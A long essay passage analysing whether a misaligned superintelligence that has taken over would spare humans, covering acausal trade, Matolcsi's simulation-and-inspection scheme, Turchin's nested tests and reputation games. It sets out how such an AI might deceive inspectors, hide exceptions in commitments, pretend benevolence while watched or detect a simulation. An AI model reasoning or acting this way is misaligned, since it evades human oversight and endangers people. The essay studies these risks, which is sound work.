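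Matolcsi and Soares disagree about how far such correlations extend. Matolcsi argues that if people now decide to pay for other civilisations' survival, this is evidence that luckier civilisations will decide to pay for ours, so in a sense our decision helps to save us. Soares compares this to a child who sees a fireman pull a woman out of a burning building and says that he would do the same if he were big and strong, but who deserves almost none of the credit for the rescue. Matolcsi thinks the comparison is fair if the rescuers' history separated from ours long ago, but not if they are genetic copies of people now alive.

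A misaligned AI presumably has less in common with a human civilisation than the child has with the fireman. The partners whose choices correlate most closely with its own may be other misaligned AIs, and few of those would ask it to look after humans.

### Three possible buyers

The most sympathetic trading partners would be the descendants of humans who succeeded at building an AI that shares their values. They might exist in other Everett branches. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world splits into these branches whenever a quantum event could turn out in more than one way, so our recent history may have gone better in some of them.

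Matolcsi wants people in those branches to pay because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. He does not ask the AI to create the best possible future, and he would judge its conduct largely by what he and other humans of 2024 would have approved of. For a buyer like him, the least the AI can do to earn the full basic payment is to leave existing people alive and free on Earth. If the AI ran them as uploads instead, it would lose eight of the ten planets he offers, but save at most one planet and avoid some delay. He proposes to raise the payment if the AI expects to lose a lot from the delay.

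These buyers may lose interest once they are safe. One commenter under Matolcsi's post compares his commitment to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answers that an adult would usually keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money that way. The commenter is unconvinced, because a rich adult hardly notices the expense as extra money does less and less for him, while a future utilitarian might produce as much happiness with each additional planet as with the last. The AI does not need to be certain that the buyers will pay, since a large enough payment would make up for some doubt.

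Aliens who want species to survive the AIs they create are another set of buyers. Greenblatt suggests that such aliens might be quite rich. He guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that even if it controlled only a thousandth, it would need just a small share of its resources to persuade AIs not to slaughter their creators. The aliens might belong to a kind of insurance pool. Before knowing whether its own AI will turn against it, each civilisation would commit to helping the unlucky ones if it turns out to be lucky itself.

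What these aliens would want in return depends on why they joined. A civilisation insuring its own people would probably want them to go on living as they choose. But a pool of very different species might struggle to agree on what a free life is, and settle for a rule that an AI's creators must not die out. To satisfy that rule, the AI would only need to keep a small breeding population in captivity.

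Soares thinks the pool would be expensive because its members' failures are correlated. He also thinks a surviving member might prefer to recreate a lost species in a simulation at home rather than pay the AI that killed it, in which case the AI would earn nothing by sparing anyone.

Aliens might also act from general kindness without any agreement. Soares observes that when people say they would rescue an alien species, they don't usually add "but only if it would have done the same for us". Such kindness does not commit the rescuer to any particular treatment, and he warns that aliens might alter humans to suit their own ideas of how creatures should be. But he has since conceded that the share of aliens who would be fulfilling an agreement is not vanishingly small.

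The least demanding traders have no interest in humans and want only a partner with a general policy of keeping bargains. If the AI never promised humans anything, it can satisfy these traders without doing anything for humans. Even if it did make a promise, the traders might ignore how it treated people who couldn't check whether the promise was kept.

Barasz and colleagues built a program that behaves this way, called PrudentBot. They wanted to improve on FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBots cooperate with each other and with FairBots, but exploit CooperateBot. Humans who release an AI on a guess resemble CooperateBot, so an AI could cheat them and remain an acceptable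 partner for everyone who checks.

Barasz and colleagues defend this behaviour with the example of a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital but almost certainly won't, which makes it a kind of CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

A trader could insist on decent treatment of third parties. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with a program only if that program cooperates with FairBot. But they do not expect JustBot to arise naturally, and humans would have to be at least as discerning as FairBot to benefit from it. Soares likewise doubts that minds that punish the exploitation of naive partners are common in the universe. Even if they were, he thinks the AI would treat naive partners well only if such minds held most of the wealth among the agents it expected to deal with. Even then, the traders would only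 be checking that the AI had kept its promise, so it could do the minimum that satisfied their reading of the promise's wording.

### Buying where it is cheapest

Soares has a more general objection to the idea that distant friends would trade for humans to have a good life here. An AI that wants paperclips makes this universe the easiest place to get paperclips, so a trading partner would have to offer it a lot to do anything else. Flourishing civilisations are easiest to create in universes whose AIs already want them, so a friendly coalition that wanted as much flourishing as possible would spend its resources there.

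The arithmetic supports him if everyone values planets in proportion to their number. An AI that gives up one planet wants more than one planet's worth of paperclips in return. The buyer therefore gives up more than one planet it could have settled with happy people, and gains one happy planet here. At Matolcsi's exchange rate, it gives up ten. Matolcsi agrees that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness.

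The deal makes sense for a buyer who would rather save this planet than populate ten others. Such a buyer might care about the people who live here, about the survival of each species that evolves, or about life continuing on the planet where it began. So Soares's objection does rule out buyers who want only happy minds in general, which removes much of the demand for happy replicas.

A civilisation that regards an accurate copy of a person as the same person could try to reconstruct the dead at home instead of trading with the AI. This may remove many buyers who would be content with uploads. One commenter on Matolcsi's post isn't sure he would want to save humans in a universe that an AI had taken over, when he could more easily recreate the Earth as a reserve in his own. The remaining buyers would tend to be those who believe that a copy is no substitute, so they would be the least willing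 to accept copies from the AI.

Stored scans are a particularly poor token to offer a distant trading partner. The partner can never collect them, so they have value to it only if the AI will later use them to bring people back.

But buyers who care about these particular humans may not care about their freedom. A conservationist might value the last wild population of a species and still be happy to see it fenced in. A buyer with that attitude to humanity would have good reason to pay for humans on Earth rather than somewhere else, but would be completely satisfied with a captive population.

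### Could the survivors afford it?

Even the most loving relatives can trade only what they own, and Soares argues that they may own too little. Someone might reasonably give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20% of branches, because they may be unsure which outcome is already nearly inevitable. If humanity is bound to fail in almost every branch that starts from today, the surviving branches make up only a tiny part of reality as a whole.

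The weight halves with each 50/50 quantum coincidence that success would require. After 75 of them, it is about one part in 38 sextillion (38 followed by 21 zeros). Soares thinks the survivors would then struggle to buy a single star from the AI with all the matter they had. He assumes that the AI values matter in proportion to its quantity, wherever that matter is.

On Greenblatt's upper estimate, the AI would give up one billionth of its resources by leaving the Earth free. That is far more than one star, because it includes what the AI would lose by delaying its expansion. The survivors have to compensate the AIs in all the branches that failed. The table shows what share of the survivors' resources this would take if they predicted perfectly and gave just enough for the AI to break even. It also shows the share they would need to give to secure humans a tenth of all resources.

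| Coincidences needed for success | Weight of surviving branches compared with failed ones | Payment for a free Earth | Payment for a tenth of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | one eighth | 8 billionths of what they have | four fifths of what they have |
| 10 | about one thousandth | about one millionth | about 100 times what they have |
| 20 | about one millionth | about one thousandth | about 100,000 times what they have |
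| 30 | about one billionth | slightly more than they have | about 100 million times what they have |
| 75 | one part in 38 sextillion | 38 trillion times what they have | about 4 sextillion times what they have |

Survivors could therefore trade for a free Earth even if success were quite rare. They could secure humans a large share of the universe only if success were common, and they would have to give up most of their own resources to do it.

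Matolcsi sees no reason to count possible histories from the present rather than from 200 years ago, when many more were still open. The successful civilisations need only be similar enough to ours that his proposal is evidence that they would make a similar one. Whether they have enough resources for the trade then depends on how often such civilisations succeed, and he thinks that probability would have to be extremely low for them to have too few.

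Soares grants part of this. Quantum events can change which people are born, so he thinks 75 well-chosen coincidences would very likely have been enough 50 years ago. His best guess is that 75 would not be enough for branches that separate from ours only a few years before the end, though he says he has not thought about it in detail. He says he chose 75 because it marks the point at which a star becomes too much to offer, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

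Greenblatt argues against odds that low. Suppose that Soares's own work reduces the probability of an AI takeover by one part in 10 billion, a modest estimate. Whether Soares was born probably depended on a small amount of quantum randomness about 35 years earlier. A single lucky event at that time could therefore change the odds of success by about one part in 10 billion, vastly more than one part in 38 sextillion. Greenblatt does not claim that this makes the trade affordable. If only one branch in 10 billion survived, the survivors would need about ten times what they own to buy a free Earth at the price in the table.

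Humans offering to pay for our survival would also have to outbid other traders. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI here will turn one planet into staples. Matolcsi expects humans to win such auctions because some of them would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would not.

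An earlier starting point gives the survivors more to spend but makes them less like us. Soares remarks that people are particular about who counts as themselves. He once saw a friend lose a quantum coin toss for a treat and mourn that the person who would eat it in the other branch was somebody else. Survivors from more distant branches also have many more lost populations to look after, and may prefer those closest to their own.

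The most promising buyers might come from branches that separated from ours within a human lifetime. Greenblatt points out that if the split was 35 years ago, many people over 50 exist on both sides of it. He thinks they would probably care about what happened to their other selves and their children at least a tenth as much as if there had been no split. Nobody alive today exists in a branch that split off 200 years ago, so its inhabitants would be rescuing strangers and might be satisfied to know that the human species had survived.

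## What would the makers of a simulation reward?

A civilisation that wants to predict an AI's behaviour can simulate it and then reward the simulated AI directly. The AI only has to suspect that someone is running its world and will reward it for good behaviour, whereas an acausal trade works only if the AI cares about paperclips in a place it will never see. The simulation's makers decide whether to reward the AI, and they can watch everything it does and read its code.

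The first proposal of this kind that Matolcsi knows of is Rolf Nelson's, posted in 2007 to the internet mailing list SL4. Nelson imagined a rogue AI in 2040 that wants to calculate something to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the whole Earth into computer hardware to do it. He publicly promised that if humans built a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to make a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it rewrote its own code to become friendly, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read this promise could not be sure that it was not the copy.

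Nelson demanded a complete conversion and offered only a finished calculation in return. That might be enough for an AI with a limited task, but an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would give up a universe in exchange. Turchin also points out that the rogue AI may not believe Nelson will ever have a friendly AI to carry out his promise.

Nelson later found a similar idea in the work of the philosopher Adam Elga, and discusses it in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In 2004 Elga had written about Dr Evil, who is planning to attack the Earth when he learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr Evil cannot tell which of the two he is. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender, but is "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspects that Elga would not give in.

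Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly mentions the idea and calls it anthropic capture. An AI is captured if it thinks it may be in a simulation and therefore tries to do what the simulators would reward. Bostrom distinguishes between controlling an AI by limiting what it can do and by giving it goals that humans share. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he thinks humans would have to do either before the AI became superintelligent. Anthropic capture is one of the methods that limit an AI. It leaves the AI's goals unchanged, so it gives the AI no reason to do more for humans than it thinks the simulators require.

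### Matolcsi's scheme

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* turns the idea into a detailed plan:

1. Humanity builds an AI that shares its values, settles a large part of the universe and sets aside a small fraction of its resources.
2. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build a powerful AI. They are realistic enough to fool an AI that is only just able to take over its world.
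3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does.
4. The AI is supposed to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It then has to change its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes much more intelligent or learns enough to tell whether it is in a simulation.
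5. The simulators and their own superintelligent AIs check whether the AI and its successors will really keep this commitment.
6. If so, the simulators reveal themselves and give the AI planets in the real universe, which it may use for almost anything except torturing sentient beings. Otherwise they stop it, and the best it can hope for is a server to run on.

An AI that had really taken over the Earth would not be inspected or given any planets. Matolcsi expects it to make the change anyway, because it can't tell whether it is one of the many simulated AIs. It would then be free to expand into the universe. As its territory grew, it would become more confident that nobody would simulate so large a world, but by then its own code would stop it from harming anyone on Earth.

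The inspection prevents an AI from earning the reward by behaving well only temporarily. Suppose an AI treats people well while it thinks someone may be watching, but plans to get rid of those people later. Until then it behaves exactly like an honest AI, so simulators who only watched it would reward both. Reading its code would reveal the plan, as well as any exception hidden in a commitment, such as a rule never to harm humans unless the AI becomes certain that its world is real. An AI might instead make an honest commitment and then build a successor without one, so the simulators check its successors too.

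Soares's example of an AI with a secret password involved the same sort of trick. The trick worked on human inspectors because the AI was more capable than they were, but the makers of a simulation would be far more capable than the AI.

The simulators still have to decide what counts as leaving people free. Matolcsi allows the AI to intervene only as much as necessary to prevent humans from destroying themselves with new technology. An AI that interpreted this broadly might close whole fields of research or quietly steer every government. The simulators could discover this by reading its code, but they would still have to judge how much interference to accept.

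### What each kind of conduct earns

Matolcsi says he would give more rewards than the two mentioned in earlier sections, which were ten planets for a free Earth and two for uploads.

| What the AI does | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alive and free on Earth | 10 planets |
| Kills some people during the takeover and leaves the rest free | 10 planets, reduced in proportion to the number killed |
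| Permanently leaves at least some human population alive and free | 2 planets |
| Finds it necessary to kill everyone physically, but runs them as uploads that have similar experiences | 2 planets |
| Leaves people free and also improves the Earth in ways the simulators approve of and its inhabitants do not really mind | 10 extra planets |
| Harms humans without any of these excuses, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation | At best, a server to run on |

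Under the schedule, the AI gets no reward for storing scans it never runs or for keeping people captive, because even the reward for a few survivors requires them to be free. Matolcsi's examples of improvements are ending animal suffering without bothering people too much and giving people who consent a pleasant afterlife as uploads. He would judge improvements conservatively, so an AI that transformed society to fit its own idea of progress would be taking a risk.

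The reduction for deaths is a weak deterrent. With about eight billion people alive, the AI loses one planet for every 800 million it kills. It would lose less than half a planet for destroying the United States, which Matolcsi admits is negligible compared with even a slightly better chance of winning control of the universe. Taken literally, the schedule also stops deterring further killing once 80% of humanity is dead, because the reward has then fallen to the two planets that the AI receives anyway if it leaves any free population at all.

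A commenter under Matolcsi's post suggests that the AI could quickly scan people's brains, kill them and revive humanity a few years later, which would avoid most of the delay to its expansion. Nelson had considered something similar in *Things that could go wrong*, a December 2007 blog post listing ways his plan might fail. He counts it as a partial win if an AI destroys the world, changes its mind and recreates a world for humans to live in. Matolcsi's schedule does not cover rebuilt people. He wants humans left physically alive, so he would presumably treat rebuilt people as uploads or survivors and give the AI two planets. A simulator who regarded them as the original people might give it all ten.

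### When uploads are the better choice

Suppose the AI values planets in proportion to their number. Leaving the Earth free loses it one planet, and running humans as uploads loses it a thousandth of a planet. It loses these only if its world is real, since a simulated planet is worth nothing to it. If p is the chance, as the AI sees it, that it is in one of these simulations, then on average:

- leaving the Earth free gains it 10p − (1 − p) planets;
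- running uploads gains it 2p − 0.001(1 − p) planets;
- killing everyone gains it nothing.

A free Earth is better for the AI than uploads only if 8p is greater than about 1 − p, which means p must be more than about 11%. Uploads are better than killing everyone if p is more than about 0.05%, so the AI does best to upload everyone when p is between about 0.05% and 11%.

| Chance of being in such a simulation | Average gain from a free Earth | Average gain from uploads | Best choice for the AI |
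|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.9989 planets | −0.0008 planets | Kill everyone |
| 0.5% | −0.945 | +0.009 | Uploads |
| 10% | +0.1 | +0.199 | Uploads |
| 20% | +1.2 | +0.399 | Free Earth |

When p is 10%, the AI gains from leaving people free but gains more from uploading them. If Matolcsi didn't reward uploads, the AI would leave the Earth free whenever p was above about 9% and kill everyone otherwise. Rewarding uploads therefore protects people from extinction when p is below 9%, but when p is between 9% and 11%, it leads the AI to upload people it would otherwise have left alone.

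Whether this is a good exchange depends on whether a person survives as an upload.

Matolcsi's wording may remove the temptation, because he offers two planets only if the AI "finds it necessary" to kill everyone physically. An AI that uploads people to save most of a planet doesn't need to kill them, and the simulators could learn its reasons by reading its code. If they enforced the condition strictly, they would give no reward for convenient uploads, but an AI that couldn't win without killing people would still have a reason to upload them. Strict enforcement would also lead an AI that could have spared people to kill them and keep no uploads where p is below 9%. To prevent this without rewarding convenient uploads, the simulators would have to increase the reward for a free Earth.

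Turchin gives at least a 50% chance that an AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that the simulation is then testing its behaviour and a 10% chance that the test concerns how it treats its creators. Multiplied together, these come to 0.5%. At that probability, an AI facing Matolcsi's schedule would upload everyone. The simulators would have to offer about 201 planets instead of ten to make a free Earth the better choice, which would still be a tiny amount for a civilisation with whole galaxies.

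They could also run more simulations. A probability of 11% corresponds to one simulated AI for every eight real ones. If civilisations like ours succeeded only once in a hundred attempts, each success would need to run about a dozen simulations to reach that ratio, and would give away little more than a hundred planets.

Matolcsi also considers an AI that thinks humans hardly ever succeed. He suggests that some simulations could contain unusually disorganised humans, so that an AI among incompetent humans would suspect that more competent ones were running its world. Others could have a much smaller universe than the real one, so that the AI would hope for a share of a bigger one. The simulators could also interfere with the AI's calculation of humanity's chances, which would give a real AI a reason to distrust its own result. He isn't sure this would be ethical.

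The example leaves out the delay to the AI's expansion. Matolcsi's upper estimate of the loss from a year's delay is one part in 100 million, and he thinks people alive today would readily pledge one part in ten million, again ten times what the AI gives up. As long as the reward for uploads increases proportionally, the thresholds stay about the same. But if the simulators offered a fixed ten planets to an AI that expected to lose several galaxies, it would refuse unless it was almost certain that it was in a simulation.

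### An AI that mainly wants to survive

Some AIs might care only about surviving, or about finishing a large but limited task. Matolcsi thinks simulators could demand much more from them than a free Earth. The simulators could require such an AI to build a successor that shares human values and give it control of everything. The successor could include a safeguard that protects the old AI and leaves it room to finish its task.

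An AI that did this in a simulation would be certain to survive or complete its task outside the simulation. If it only left humans free on Earth, the simulators would toss a coin to decide whether it survived. If it harmed people unnecessarily, its chance of surviving would be at most 25%.

Handing over power therefore raises the AI's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, but only if the AI is in a simulation. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance of that. It should hand over power if doing so in the real world would lower its chance of survival by less than about 5.5 percentage points. A well-built safeguard might keep the loss below that. In this case the simulators could obtain nearly the whole universe for humans, because the AI has little use for it.

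Token fulfilment would be creating a successor that looked friendly but secretly served the old AI. The simulators would inspect the successor, so this deception should fail, just as it failed to hide a broken commitment.

An AI that values survival might respond by conquering the universe, simulating its own early life many times and giving every copy a long and successful future. Its younger self would then think it was probably in one of those simulations and so could safely keep power. Nelson had already listed something like this among the ways his plan might fail. Matolcsi does not know which offer the AI would prefer, but he thinks it would still leave humans alive, because that takes few resources and improves its chances if humans are running the simulation.

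### Why would simulators care about humans?

Soares accepts that copies of him probably exist in simulations somewhere, but he sees no particular reason to expect the makers of those simulations to reward a paperclip-making AI for "being nice to the monkeys".

Matolcsi replies that the AI should ask who would want to simulate the Earth at the time when humans build powerful AI. The obvious candidates are the successors of the people who lived through that time, and these successors may be humans or the AIs that defeated them. He thinks humans have at least as much reason as the AIs to run such simulations, and probably more. He also hopes an AI will take his public proposal as evidence that similar people who kept control carried out such plans.

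Turchin gives reasons that do not depend on humans. An AI that wants to improve itself will build new versions, and it may test them in simulations to see whether they turn against their creator. A version that killed its creators there would be a bad one to release. Other simulators might want to test how an AI makes decisions rather than what its goals are. They could give it an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and see whether it still treated its creators fairly. Turchin compares this to judging someone's morals by how they treat pets, children and employees.

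A parent AI that tested its successors in this way would care about loyalty, which is different from wanting humans to flourish. It might be satisfied with a successor that kept its creators safe in storage, since the parent would mainly want assurance that the successor would never attack it. A simulator testing respect for weaker beings would ask for more, but might accept whatever the AI sincerely believed was good for those beings. Of these simulators, only the descendants of people like us have an obvious reason to reward an AI for keeping humans in particular free.

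Matolcsi admits that there may be so many possible simulators with different goals that the AI ignores them all, or obeys whichever seems most likely. But simulators who reward nothing would strengthen the case for a free Earth, because the planet that the AI gives up in their simulations is not real either. If the AI thought there was a 50% chance of being in a simulation that rewarded nothing, a free Earth would become better than uploads once p reached about 5.6% instead of 11%. The danger comes from simulators who reward something incompatible with human freedom. An AI's descendants, for example, might want to see their ancestor win quickly.

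One commenter expects the victorious AI to compete with the human simulators. If humans had only a tiny chance of winning, the AI would have far more resources across all possible outcomes, so it could run far more simulations. These could be crude and brief, just good enough to fool its younger self. Matolcsi answers that running simulations takes few resources, and that the AI would also have to match the planets humans offer.

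The commenter doubts that the number of simulations should matter. An AI that reasons well about the whole of reality would consider only how likely humans were to succeed and how many planets they would give. Matolcsi agrees, but he wants to influence AIs that reason less perfectly. A million simulations that give ten planets each use about the same resources as one that gives ten million, and they might persuade an AI that simply considers whether it is more likely to be inside a simulation than outside.

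### Offers and threats

Nelson promised to switch off any copy that misbehaved, and Turchin asks future benevolent AIs to punish simulated AIs that do not imitate benevolence. An AI could protect itself by refusing to give in to threats, because simulators who knew it would refuse would have no reason to threaten it. Soares expects any sensible AI to have such a policy.

Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten an AI with torture, mainly because it would be wrong. He presents his own plan as an offer rather than a threat. Whether it is an offer depends on what would have happened if the simulators had not tried to influence the AI. In that case, they would not have created the simulated copies. For most goals, an AI that refuses to cooperate and receives a server is still better off than if it had never existed. For the same reason, he gives uncooperative AIs that want to survive some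 chance of survival.

Soares is not convinced that this works for every AI. Some AIs might care about how well their copies fare on average, giving more weight to experiences that more copies have. If simulators created a huge number of copies and gave them very little unless they obeyed, such an AI would be worse off than if the simulators had left it alone, so it would treat the plan as a threat and ignore it.

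An AI might also refuse a simulator's offers. Nelson's list of failures includes an AI with a basic goal of not letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments, even when complying would help it achieve its other goals. People would be no safer from such an AI than if no simulator existed.

Other AIs on his list never seriously consider that they might be in a simulation. An AI's designers might have built in the assumption that its world is real, or the AI might have evolved that assumption because it was useful. It might also reason badly about probability, or destroy the world before it has thought about the question. Nelson points out that such AIs would do better on average if they took the possibility seriously. Matolcsi expects an AI clever enough to take over the world to do so, but he notes that some politically shrewd people would still laugh at the argument.

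Donald Hobson, replying to an early version of Turchin's text, objected that an AI that cares only about the real world would act as if its world were real, because nothing it does matters if it is in a simulation. This would be a good objection if simulators offered only a pleasant simulated future, but under Matolcsi's plan, the AI's behaviour in the simulation determines how many real planets it receives. The behaviour also has real effects in a case Turchin describes, where the AI's creators test it before releasing it and never release it if it fails.

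A reward in planets can still be worthless to the AI or unacceptable to those offering it. Matolcsi worries about an AI with cruel goals, or with plans for the particular humans in its own world. He would try to negotiate a substitute. An AI that loved fox-hunting might accept 30 planets of robot foxes that feel nothing instead of ten planets of real ones. If no substitute is possible, the AI has nothing to gain by cooperating.

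An AI could also infer from Matolcsi's ethics that its world is real. He would never create an AI that was miserable and could never become glad to exist. An AI in that condition could therefore conclude that nobody like him was simulating it, and kill everyone without fear of losing a reward. Matolcsi accepts this risk rather than create such AIs, and he thinks they are unlikely to arise anyway.

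### Could the AI tell the difference?

Soares argues that humans with present-day technology could not build a simulation that would fool a superintelligence. Matolcsi agrees, but his simulators are a civilisation that has spread across galaxies, and they only have to fool an AI that has just become able to take over the world. If necessary, they could use a real planet surrounded by a shell of artificial stars, let life evolve there and monitor it with tiny robots. They could also alter what the AI perceives and thinks. The AI would not know what kinds of computer exist outside its world, or even whether the same laws of physics apply there.

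The AI might try to expose a simulation by running calculations that would overload the simulators' computers, by colonising distant space, or by building a successor clever enough to notice mistakes. Matolcsi's rules forbid all three until the AI has made its commitment.

Soares still thinks it would be hard to convince a simulated superintelligence that it might be a young AI in the real world. The simulators might have to interfere with its internal checks, which would make a fair trade difficult and come close to a threat. If an AI could tell whether it was in a simulation, the simulators' offer would have much less influence on a real AI.

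He accepts that the simulation's makers could avoid this problem by finding a real alien civilisation in their territory that was about to build a misaligned AI. But he asks why they would then hide when they could introduce themselves, buy the AI's creators from it for one star and give those creators a second star. The AI would only need to have kept copies of its creators to sell. Stored scans would then be valuable because the buyer, unlike a distant acausal partner, could collect them and bring the people back.

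Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be actors from outside the simulation, or beings that behave like people but have no experiences, so that nobody suffers in the takeover. But he would reward the AI for uploading people only if the uploads have experiences similar to those of physical people. If the simulated humans had no experiences, the simulators could not check this by looking at the uploads. They would have to work out whether the AI's method would have preserved the experiences of real people.

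Research on current AI models shows how hard it is to judge an AI that takes account of who is watching. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, begin with the problem that a model can give the right output for the wrong reason. For example, researchers rewarded a game-playing AI for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that when a model's behaviour depends on its oversight, it can be very difficult to see how the model would behave in other circumstances. Researchers therefore have to give the model a new belief, such as that nobody monitors its actions in a certain setting, and see what changes. This work shows why good behaviour in a test is weak evidence, but it settles very little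 about a superintelligence, because telling a laboratory test from ordinary use may be far easier than telling a real universe from a simulation built by a civilisation that controls several galaxies.

### Waiting for the truth

An AI that cannot tell whether its world is real might leave humans alone while it makes itself intelligent enough to find out. It would then kill everyone if its world was real, or keep behaving well and collect its reward if it was in a simulation.

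Matolcsi's deadline is meant to prevent this. An AI fails if it makes itself much more intelligent before it has changed its code, however well it has treated people in the meantime. It has to choose while it is still uncertain, and it cannot change its mind afterwards.

Waiting would also save the AI less than it might seem, because most of what it loses by sparing humans comes from the delay at the beginning. By the time it discovered the truth, it would already have lost this, and killing everyone would gain it only one more planet. An AI that cared only about such gains would still take the planet, so humans would need the protection of the commitment.

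The deadline may conflict with the demand for a reliable commitment. To guarantee that none of its successors will ever harm humans, the AI has to solve much of the problem that its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi lets it take as long as it needs, and he thinks a careful AI would have to do this work anyway before building anything more intelligent than itself. But it has to do the work without first becoming much more intelligent, and it may not be able to. If it tried and failed, humans would be in danger even though the AI had meant to fulfil the terms.

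### A test that never seems to end

Turchin tries to solve the same problem by making sure that the AI never learns whether it is in a simulation. He suggests testing AIs in simulations inside other simulations, with the number of levels chosen at random. An AI built in China could not rule out that it was an American AI in a simulated China. If it escaped from one level, it might end up in another that looked just as real, where someone would see what it had done and switch it off.

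Turchin thinks that announcing such tests might be enough, since an AI that read the announcement would give it some probability of being true. The AI would also not know who its real owners were or what they wanted, so he hopes it would treat everyone well instead of trying to please one group.

Becoming powerful would not prove to the AI that the test was over, because simulators could distort its sense of its own age and abilities. It might believe it had ruled a galaxy for a million years when it was a small program started that morning. Matolcsi's AI, by contrast, would eventually become fairly sure that its world was real, though he agrees that it should have some doubts about its own perceptions.

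Turchin wants the evidence for a simulation to remain weak because an AI that faced an obvious test would only pretend to be benevolent. But an AI given only hints might also pretend, for as long as it thinks a test is likely enough. Simulators who could not inspect its code would never discover its real motives.

However, a pretence that lasted forever might be almost as good for the humans as sincerity. If the AI could never rule out that someone was watching, and the watcher would notice any mistreatment, the AI would have to leave people free for as long as it existed. They would be in danger only if the AI became confident enough that no one was watching to stop pretending, or found a form of mistreatment that the watcher did not mind.

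Turchin's argument is less convincing about how much the AI would give up. He says that a 0.5% chance of being switched off should make it willing to use at least 0.5% of its resources to avoid this, about 5,000 times the one-millionth he asks for. This reasoning suits an AI that values its own survival above all else. An AI that wants paperclips loses nothing by being switched off in a simulation, apart from any reward it might have earned, because the galaxies it seemed to control were never real. To get a millionth of the real universe from such an AI, the simulators would have to offer it something worth about 200 times as much in their own universe. Turchin's simulators offer no such reward, so his test could keep a paperclip-making AI uncertain forever and still give it no reason to spare anyone.

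## What would other AIs and aliens conclude from how humans were treated?

Even an AI that is certain its world is real may expect to meet other powerful agents in it. Rival AIs might hold territory nearby from the beginning, and alien civilisations might arrive millions of years later. If these agents decide whether to trade with the AI or fight it based on how they expect it to treat them, the AI has a reason to care what they learn from its treatment of humans.

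### How a reputation forms

Economists explained how reputations work by solving a puzzle about chain stores. Reinhard Selten had imagined a monopolist with shops in many towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. If one does, the monopolist can share the market peacefully or start a price war that hurts them both. The monopolist has no reason to fight the last competitor, because nobody is left to frighten off. The last competitor will therefore open a shop whatever happened before, so fighting the second-last achieves nothing either, and the same argument works all the way back to the first. This is puzzling because it seems obvious that the monopolist should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

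Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show that a little doubt changes the result. Suppose the competitors think there is a 10% chance that the monopolist enjoys price wars, and each would gain as much from opening a shop in peace as it would lose in a price war. Even a monopolist that hates price wars is then willing to fight early competitors to hide this, so competitors stay away until only three are left. If the chance is one in 1,000, they stay away until only nine are left.

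The monopolist loses this reputation if it shares a single market, because every later competitor then concludes that it does not enjoy fighting and opens a shop. Kreps and Wilson suggest that fragility makes a reputation more powerful, since its owner has to avoid even one lapse. They mention reputations for benevolence as well as toughness, and the same reasoning applies to both.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines a player's reputation as the beliefs about its unknown characteristics that others use to predict its behaviour. In the paper's version of the chain-store game, competitors suspect that the monopolist may follow a simple rule of repeating its past behaviour in similar circumstances. Without this suspicion, they would have no reason to pay attention to its past. Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more to a player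 that expects to use it often and cares about the distant future.

An AI would therefore treat humans well to protect its reputation only if it expected enough later encounters with agents that were unsure of its motives. Those agents would also have to see some similarity between the humans' position and their own, which an alien superintelligence might not.

### Two reputations

An AI that promised to keep humanity alive and then shut a few hundred people in a shelter would have kept the letter of its agreement. This would reassure an observer who wanted to know whether the AI does what its agreements literally require, but it would alarm one who wanted to know how the AI treats people who cannot resist.

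The AI thus has two reputations to consider, one for keeping agreements as written and one for treating the powerless well. Giving humans only a token can ruin its reputation for how it treats the powerless, even if it keeps to the wording of an agreement. If the AI never promised humans anything, it can kill everyone without damaging its reputation for keeping agreements.

An observer as powerful as the AI would mostly care about agreements with it. The observer could write precise terms, check that the AI was following them and retaliate if it wasn't. Humans could do none of this, so the observer could infer very little about its own fate from theirs. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics, because they can tell whether a car works, and cheats anyone who looks gullible. Humans are like the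 gullible customers, and the observer is like a mechanic, who has no reason to expect the same treatment.

Two superintelligences may not need reputations. If they can read each other's minds, they don't have to infer each other's motives from past conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that the two could supervise the building of a third superintelligence that both trust, and gradually hand over power to it.

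A weak civilisation would care much more about how the AI treats the powerless. It couldn't check whether the AI was keeping its word, so it would want to know what had happened to the last people in that position. But the AI could take whatever a weak civilisation owned, so it would have little reason to want that civilisation's good opinion.

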